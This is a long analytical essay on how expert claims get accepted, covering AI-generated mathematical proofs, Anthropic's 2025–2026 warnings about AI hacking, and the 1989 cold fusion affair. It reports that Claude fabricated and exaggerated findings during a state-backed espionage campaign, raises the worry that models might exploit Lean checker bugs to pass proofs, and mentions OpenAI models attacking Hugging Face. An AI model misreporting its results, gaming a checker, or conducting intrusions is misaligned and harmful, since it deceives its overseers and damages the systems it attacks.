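### The Leiden Declaration

On the same day, a working group of 16 people, most of them mathematicians, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. In a recommendation to governments headed "Don't believe the hype", the working group warned that technology companies had a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products could do, and advised officials to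 consult experts, "including mathematicians", instead of relying on press releases.

The advice was about whom to ask. An official who followed it in October 2025 would have asked Bloom and got the right answer, and one who followed it in late May 2026 would have heard that the unit distance proof was correct. That heading looks like another case of experts dismissing a breakthrough only in hindsight, because AI models went on to solve hundreds of open problems within five months.

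Most of the Declaration is about credit, reliability and control of research. The working group asked mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, to trace and cite the human work that a model has drawn on, and to take full responsibility for errors. It wanted credit to "belong to humans". It objected to companies that train models on papers without the authors' consent or announce results in a blog post before there is a paper to examine. It also feared that researchers would choose questions because machines could handle them, rather than because they mattered. A person could agree with all of this and still expect AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis soon. The group even advised professional bodies to prepare in case somebody claimed major results "using unconventional means".

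The dates also make it less likely that the Declaration was a reaction to the unit distance proof. The work grew out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025, before Weil's post, and the group drafted the text over the following eight months. OpenAI's proof appeared 13 days before the Declaration.

### How a computer checks a proof

Some results are easy to check. In July 2026 mathematicians learned that the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map. Terence Tao of UCLA wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it was extremely quick to verify. Anyone could check it by entering the formulas into algebra software.

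A long proof is harder to check, because one wrong step can invalidate it and a human referee may need months to read every line. Proof assistants are programs that check proofs. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. The user writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and each step has to follow by fixed rules from the axioms or from theorems that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If it accepts them all, a reader who trusts the kernel only has to make sure that the theorem in the code is the right one.

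Those conditions are less trivial than they sound. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, set out four questions to ask about any such proof in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the statement in the code match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove that statement, and not some other one?
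4. Is the proof valid, or does it depend on a bug in the kernel?

For the first question, Buzzard gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A Lean expert would notice this at once. A similar slip would be much harder to notice in the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalised, because the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. How soon people can be sure of a result can therefore depend more on the length of its statement than on the length of its proof.

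The fourth question became pressing in 2026, when AI models got good at finding bugs in proof checkers. The usual precaution is to export the finished proof and run it through several checkers written by different people, in the hope that they don't share a bug (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, also built a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. Some people worried that an AI model might exploit a bug in Lean to avoid doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not seen one try unless asked to.

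Lean has existed for over a decade, but until recently it did little to speed up acceptance because people had to write the code by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its models had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. Buzzard, who had been working on a formal proof of the same theorem, announced in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that Anthropic had beaten him to it.

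### 372 problems in a day

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Two weeks later the company wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 other open problems, and that the pace had surprised OpenAI's mathematicians.

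OpenAI released the results on 6 October, in 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product anyone could buy.

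Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it failed on roughly nine out of ten. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. He had no reason to think the rest would fail his tests, but people had not yet run all the tests.

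OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof. Such an error rate is ordinary in research, as Leech and colleagues say, but it shows why a mathematician might accept one result from the release on the first day and wait months before accepting another.

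Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' comments from that week, and most of them already believed that something enormous had happened. Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, "was complete science fiction". Roman Sauer recognised an unusual trick of his own in the solutions to two unrelated problems and wrote, "I am stunned." Xiaolei Wu found nearly all the major open problems in group theory on the list of solved problems. He had expected this to happen about a year later. He noticed that some people were still saying the problems solved in their fields weren't very important.

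Several mathematicians were also angry. Henry Wilton wrote that a company bent on wrecking his profession could hardly have chosen a better method. He complained that OpenAI had submitted nothing to journals and had not shared basic information about its failures. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics stated that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Neither complaint depends on the proofs being wrong. Mathematicians who resented OpenAI mostly accepted its results, or at least agreed to check them, unlike Ernest Archdeacon, whose resentment of the Wrights had helped him to doubt that they had flown.

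### Proofs that nobody has read

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the day after the release, is the best account of what checking the proofs involved. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast algorithm can give even slightly better approximate answers than existing ones do. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. Aaronson was "pretty sure" the proof was right because it came with a Lean certificate, but he thought that almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human.

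Moshkovitz read the paper that night. She said it felt like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics", with irrelevant citations and earlier results invoked without explaining why they applied. She needed another AI model's help to work out what one part of the argument claimed. But she could see that the proof rested on a strange new code, unlike any of the constructions people had been trying, and that there was a lot to learn from it.

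A human-written proof usually both convinces mathematicians and teaches them something. The Leiden working group listed both among the purposes of proofs. Lean's kernel can establish that a theorem is true without showing anyone why. Wilton expected it to take months to go through the proofs he cared about. Later in October, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) used *oai-math-revised* to invite students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers so that people could read them. Johannes Schmitt had also helped draft the Leiden Declaration.

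In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) accepted that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems", but argued that rushing to turn all known mathematics into code could do lasting damage. Later that month, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to work out how their field should adapt (Proofs and Prompts, *Recommendations from the Harvard CMSA summit on Math and AI*, 2026).

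On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. This is half of another million-dollar problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But they complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026) that the proof did not properly credit the human work behind it, a problem the Leiden working group had worried about.

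### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is the sum

*ζ*(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to values of *s* where the sum itself doesn't settle down. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every complex number *s* at which the function equals zero has a real part of ½. If so, the number of primes below any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out, so mathematicians have learned not to get excited.

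On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a proof. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, with no paper. That afternoon EconoTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof* (2026) correctly reported that no independent mathematician had publicly validated the files.

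Less than 21 hours after that report, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They had gone through the four questions Buzzard had published eight days before Alpöge's announcement. The statement was easy to check because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the one in Mathlib, and several checkers, including Breitner's, accepted the exported proof.

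Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, finished his own check the same day. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depend on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. A second kernel checked the nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results behind the theorems and found no errors.

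The response to a second proof suggests that mathematicians had not simply become credulous about AI after the shocks of the autumn. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without Lean. Readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Within about a day, mathematicians had accepted the proof Alpöge announced and found faults in Masullo's.

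Mathematicians are much further from understanding the proof. Alpöge said that written versions of it ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein has produced a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements and proves none of them outright. Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years.

On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture that VP and VNP are different. The conjecture dates from the late 1970s, and computer scientists regard it as a warm-up for P versus NP. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant of a large table quickly, and the conjecture says that no comparably short sequence of additions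 and multiplications gives the permanent. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound.

### What the proofs imply about AI

By late November few informed people doubted the theorems, and the argument had moved to what they meant beyond mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his view.

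Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was less impressed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would rapidly improve itself past every human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work. Checking more proofs would not close the gap of years between the two forecasts.

The main reason for caution is that mathematics suits AI unusually well. The Leiden working group pointed out in June that computers can check formal proofs without human help, so a company can generate as many problems as it likes and train a model on the results. The group called it an "assumption" that skill at proving theorems would carry over to reasoning in general. A biologist has no comparable software for checking an idea and may wait months for an experiment. On this view, the proofs are good evidence of what AI can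 do in fields where answers are easy to check, such as programming, and weaker evidence about other fields.

The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture was general-purpose, and building AI partly involves writing code and measuring whether it works. Patel's inference from mathematics to AI research is therefore stronger than the inference that every other field will follow by 2030. The failures on nine-tenths of the problems OpenAI tried are weak evidence that the model's abilities are limited, since the company had picked hard open problems and most of the solutions came from one attempt.

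In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalled that 20 years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Clay problem. Now that it had, he wrote, people said that of course AI could do that, and named some other feat that would change their minds. Changing the test is sometimes fair. People once thought chess needed general intelligence, and had good reason to think otherwise once they saw how computers played it. But people who change the test ought to admit that AI has passed the old one, and Aaronson complained that they didn't.

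The acceptance delay for both of the best-documented results was a day or less. The five dates are these:

1. First claim: 20 May 2026 for the unit distance disproof, and 20 November 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis. Weil's false claim about the Erdős problems came in October 2025.
2. Decisive evidence: 20 May 2026 for unit distance, since the outside mathematicians had already checked the proof, and 21 November 2026 for Riemann.
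3. Specialists' acceptance: the same two days. For many of the October results without a complete Lean proof, it was still to come.
4. Wider acceptance: 21 November 2026 for Riemann, when the *Guardian* reported that "Experts say the claim checks out", as Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes it. Some members of the public still denied the unit distance result in June.
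5. Official action: 21 September 2026 at the latest, when OpenAI announced that it was working with an independent group of mathematicians on how to release its results.

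## Warnings about AI hacking ability, 2025 and 2026

Within five months, Anthropic issued two warnings that its own AI models had become dangerously good at breaking into computers. In November 2025 it reported that spies had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign. In April 2026 it held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. Such warnings are much harder to check than an AI proof, which a doubtful mathematician can download and run through a proof checker. Publishing all the evidence for a warning could help criminals, and the company may profit from the attention.

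### The espionage report

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025), a group backed by the Chinese state tried to break into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded with a handful. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic noticed the operation in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts and warning the organisations affected.

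The company estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the main decisions. It also admitted that Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have login details that did not work.

Security researchers complained that they could check almost none of this. A company that reports an attack normally publishes indicators of compromise, digital traces that let other organisations search their own networks for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a researcher quoted in heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, pointed out that Anthropic had published none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts this with an October report by the security firm Volexity, which gave such details about another group of hackers who seemed to be using AI.

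The complaint was fair, but the missing traces would have proved less than the critics implied. They could have confirmed that somebody attacked a network, but not whether a person or a model chose each step. Volexity itself warned that no single piece of data can prove that hackers used a language model. The evidence for the 80–90% figure was in Anthropic's own records, which is one argument for letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies.

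The 90% figure is also hard to interpret. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. If Claude worked for four hours and the person for ten minutes, the person did only 4% of the work, measured by time, but could have stopped the attack. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted the 90% figure and called the operation "a hybrid model". Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University also suspected exaggeration, but thought there was cause for concern because ready-made AI tools make spying easier. Alexander Graham Bell, by contrast, had believed in the Wrights' flights but doubted that they mattered.

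Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get AI models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. His experience was a reason for caution, but a state-backed group may have had more time and patience than he did.

Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that the company was "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun was not neutral either, since Meta had released open models. A false alarm from 2024, described in The Stack, was a better reason for distrust. Anthropic's security chief had claimed that an earlier model could find complex flaws in software, but the researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the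 model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix.

On 26 November, 13 days after the report, three Republican chairmen in Congress asked Anthropic to testify. The House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), calls the operation "partially autonomous", which is more cautious than Anthropic's description. The hearing took place on 17 December, and the committee's official record of it is *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025).

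Afterwards Rob Lee of SANS, a security training organisation, treated the campaign as established fact. He wrote in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that it had "actually happened" and that the hackers had gone after about 30 American targets, though Anthropic had described targets in several countries. A hearing may make a claim more respectable, but Anthropic's testimony was not independent evidence for its own report.

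### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

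Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and repair flaws before others had equally capable models. It offered up to $100 million of free use and promised a public report within 90 days.

This time outsiders could check some of the evidence. Anthropic described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that handles video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw. Maintainers had already fixed both flaws, so describing them did little harm.

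For many flaws that nobody had repaired yet, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Any change to the document changes the code, so Anthropic could publish the details later and prove that it had written them by 7 April. The Wright brothers had no comparable way to prove what they knew without revealing it. But the hash could not show whether a flaw was real, so readers still had to wait to find out.

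The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, supported the restriction on the day it was announced. Others thought it was too convenient. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who accepted some of the results but objected that "you can’t evaluate it yourself" and that people's part in them was unclear. Marcus, who had doubted deep learning for years, replied that AI does not need general intelligence to cause harm. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism, put himself at "50/50".

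Part of this argument was about whether the model was a leap or the next step. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argued that it was about as good as expected given its larger size and the months that had passed, but that it had crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became frightening. The distinction is useful because a model can improve at the expected rate and still be the first one that is dangerous to release.

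### What the testers measured

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, published its own tests within about a week. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

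The second kind was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, which the institute thought would take a person 20 hours in total. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate accurately. A model that succeeded half the time would have three or fewer successes in ten about one time in six. But a single complete takeover shows that the ability exists, which was the main thing in doubt.

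The simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because no defenders responded and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* incorrectly reported this as a finding that the model could not reliably do so, which nobody had tested.

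In May the institute reported that a newer version had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. The research group Epoch AI later identified this version as the one that Glasswing's partners had received on 7 April. The institute's first test had evidently used an earlier, weaker version, so its April results understated the abilities of the model that Anthropic had restricted. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* instead presents the improvement as abilities the model had gained in a month.

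The same confusion affected comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and that its release had not caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) gives two reasons why the models looked equal. Some testers had used the early version of Mythos Preview, and several of the tests were so easy that both models got nearly full marks, so the scores couldn't show which was better.

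Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, into a single score. The April version scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% range 3 to 13 months), at a level the trend would have reached in about November. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range 1 to 5 months). The two ranges overlap, but newer and harder tests also showed a large gap between the models.

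Anthropic's researchers said the model's ability to exploit flaws was a main reason for the restriction. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote on 22 May, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that they had worried most about the model's ability to build complete attacks, not just find flaws. Independent testing supports this part of the warning best.

### Finding flaws

Epoch AI had no public test hard enough to measure how well AI finds flaws, so it counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations. The monthly count was 2.42 times the 2025 baseline in April and 3.62 times the baseline in May.

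The increase coincided with both Mythos Preview and a lot of new spending. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent $100 million on using it. The security company AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. But recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unprompted, so this is only moderate evidence that the older models were as good.

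The organisations that used the model also disagreed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The model found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and reported four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools. But curl is among the world's most heavily checked programs, and several AI scanners had already checked it, so perhaps there was little left to find.

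Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding software flaws but that earlier models had been too. Mythos Preview had clearer advantages in raising fewer false positives and being more accurate at identifying which flaws were serious, both of which save people a lot of time. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. By June, the evidence supported the claim about exploiting flaws, but the claim about finding them remained unsettled.

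### Official responses

The software maintainers acted first, because they had flaws to repair. In April the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install updates, control access to their systems and keep proper logs. It also planned harder tests with active defenders. The Decoder, a technology news site, judged that the institute's results at least partly supported the restriction.

Policy researchers mostly accepted the warning. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, repeated Anthropic's main findings as fact. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action, though it noted that models had already been capable in 2025.

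It is harder to tell what the US government did because of Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been discussing the model with officials before announcing it, and President Donald Trump issued an order on AI in June. The government also temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). But the Pentagon was trying to label the company itself a security risk, so the ban is weak evidence of what officials believed about AI and hacking.

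In July a group of OpenAI's models attacked a real company, the AI firm Hugging Face, rather than a simulated network. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the attack as a reason to slow AI development and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be capable of "taking over the entire internet".

On 6 October, Anthropic widened access to its models' advanced security abilities through a new programme for professionals who qualified. The programme had three levels of access, and Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into it.

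### The president's statements

Trump responded to Amodei's essay within a day. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 13 September that Trump had played down the risks and rejected a slowdown, but said guardrails could be added. The next day, according to ABC News, he dismissed fears that AI would seize control or wipe people out as a "HOAX", along with "all other things bad". *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) noted that this was the third day running he had resisted calls for safety rules.

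The president was mainly rejecting a forecast that AI would take over the world, which nobody had demonstrated it could do. A person could reject that forecast and still accept that Mythos Preview could break into a network. But the phrase "all other things bad" is broad enough to include hacking. In the same series of posts, he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with there being nothing to fear.

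Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. LeCun had argued almost the reverse, that Anthropic exaggerated the danger because regulation would hurt its rivals. If Trump was right that regulation would bankrupt the companies, their leaders had less reason to invent a danger, and he should have found their warnings more credible.

Two weeks later Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. The task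 force's stated purpose was to keep America ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, so it was at best partly a response to the warnings.

In November Trump told *60 Minutes* that AI's risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", as long as they did not put the country far behind China. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) treats this as a sign of some openness. He had said much the same about guardrails on 13 September, so the change from "hoax" may be smaller than it looks.

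On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Reports differ on whether he then opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation", and the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) also uses "robust". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) uses "globalist", which would leave more room for American rules. In both versions, though, he also opposed "anything to control and stifle" the technology. The pool's excerpts mentioned no new order or law.

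By then the president had accepted that AI had dangers, but not that they required binding rules. The five dates for the two warnings are:

| | Espionage campaign | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First claim | 13 November 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
| Decisive evidence | Still open for the claim that AI did 80–90% of the work | Mid-April 2026 for the ability to carry out attacks, and June at the latest for the leap in exploiting flaws; still open for a leap in finding them |
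| Specialists' acceptance | Still open for the degree of autonomy | About June 2026 for exploiting flaws; still open for finding them |
| Wider acceptance | Partial, after the hearing of 17 December 2025 | Partial, among policy researchers |
| Official action | Still open, since a hearing is only an inquiry | 7 April 2026 for Anthropic's restriction; still open for binding US rules |

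## Claims that deserved doubt

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion, the reaction that powers the Sun, in a small glass cell at room temperature. If they were right, the world had a cheap and almost endless source of energy. Most physicists stopped taking the claim seriously within six weeks, and nothing since has shown that the physicists were wrong. The record of expert doubt includes cases like this one as well as those of the Wright brothers and continental drift, where the doubters were wrong.

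### Heat without neutrons

Pons and Fleischmann passed an electric current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron in its nucleus. One electrode was a rod of palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen, and they thought deuterium nuclei were fusing inside it. According to Physics Today's *Doubts Grow as Many Attempts at Cold Fusion Fail*, published that June, they reported more than 10 watts of excess heat per cubic centimetre of palladium for over 120 hours. At best, the cell seemed to release heat four times as fast as they supplied energy. They also found one morning that an electrode had melted and part of the apparatus had been destroyed.

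Heat alone doesn't prove fusion, but neutrons would be good evidence for it. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time. Each fusion yields roughly 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so 10 watts requires

10 ÷ (6 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ fusions a second

and should produce nearly 10¹³ neutrons a second. Pons and Fleischmann reported about 10⁴, which is roughly a billion times too few. Goodstein (1994), in *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, recalls asking a nuclear physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) about the claim on the evening of the press conference. The physicist replied, "If it were true, they'd both be dead."

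### Thirty-nine days

Hundreds of laboratories tried the Utah cold fusion experiment because the equipment was simple and the potential reward was enormous, but they had to work from news reports. At Caltech, two young chemists in Nathan Lewis's laboratory started on 24 March with what they had read in the *Los Angeles Times*. They guessed wrong twice about which salt to add to the heavy water, and did not see the Utah paper for about a week. *Quest for Fusion* (1989), in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes how a Geiger counter near one of the cells registered bursts of radiation that came from the luminous paint on a chemist's watch. The bursts grew stronger whenever he stepped forward with his hands in his pockets.

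Some of the early results were positive. Two groups at Texas A&M University measured 10–25% more heat than they put in, and a group at Stanford University also found excess heat. All three saw the excess with heavy water but not with ordinary water, which was the right control. In Italy, Francesco Scaramuzzi's group detected bursts of neutrons from titanium shavings in deuterium gas. A team at Georgia Tech also reported neutrons, but withdrew the claim after finding that its detector gave false readings when the temperature changed.

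The Caltech group found neither heat nor radiation. It lent its cells to physicists with a neutron detector 100,000 times more sensitive than Utah's, and ran one careful copy of the experiment for more than 450 hours. It also looked for mistakes that could produce the Utah results. An unstirred cell develops hot spots, so a thermometer in the wrong place will read too high. Lewis found that the most impressive heat figures depended on an assumed voltage that he thought was about six times too low. Underestimating the input energy by that much can make a loss look like a fourfold gain. Physicists at MIT showed that the radiation signal the Utah group had offered as evidence of neutrons had the wrong shape and intensity.

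Lewis and his colleague Steven Koonin presented the case against cold fusion on 1 May, at a meeting of the American Physical Society in Baltimore. Goodstein considers the matter effectively over from that day, 39 days after the press conference. He admits he is a friend of the Caltech scientists, but he is also an old friend and collaborator of Scaramuzzi. The society's press release, *Cold Fusion, Pulsars, and Z Particles at the APS Baltimore Meeting* (1989), reports that nearly forty speakers offered "very little support" for the Utah experiment. A week later Pons and Fleischmann said they had lost confidence in their neutron measurements, though they stood by their claim of heat.

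The American government took longer to reach a conclusion. On 26 April, five days before the Baltimore session, the University of Utah's president suggested that Congress put $25 million to $40 million towards a cold fusion institute. The Energy Secretary appointed a panel instead. Its draft report in July found the evidence "not persuasive", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisers Urge Halting Federal ‘Cold Fusion’ Research*. The final version, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), advised against any special funding. The board approved it on 8 November, 33 weeks after the claim. The panel estimated that American laboratories had by then spent tens of millions of dollars on the subject.

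The panel did not declare cold fusion impossible. Even cold fusion's strongest supporters said that the experiment worked only sometimes, for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any failure as one of the times it didn't work. Norman Ramsey, a co-chairman of the panel, insisted on a preamble admitting that nobody could prove or disprove every claim. He told Physics Today, for its article *Fusion in a Flask*, that the panel chose the word "persuasive" deliberately, and added, "That's not to say it's untrue."

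Those who doubted cold fusion have had no reason to change their minds. A group of institutions tried again decades later, in case the claim had been dismissed too soon, and reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that they had yet to find any evidence of the effect. In 2025 researchers in Canada used electrochemistry to raise the rate of fusion in palladium, but their result does not support Pons and Fleischmann's claim. They were also bombarding the metal with a beam of fast deuterium ions, and the device uses far more energy than it makes, according to Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025).

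### A recipe that worked

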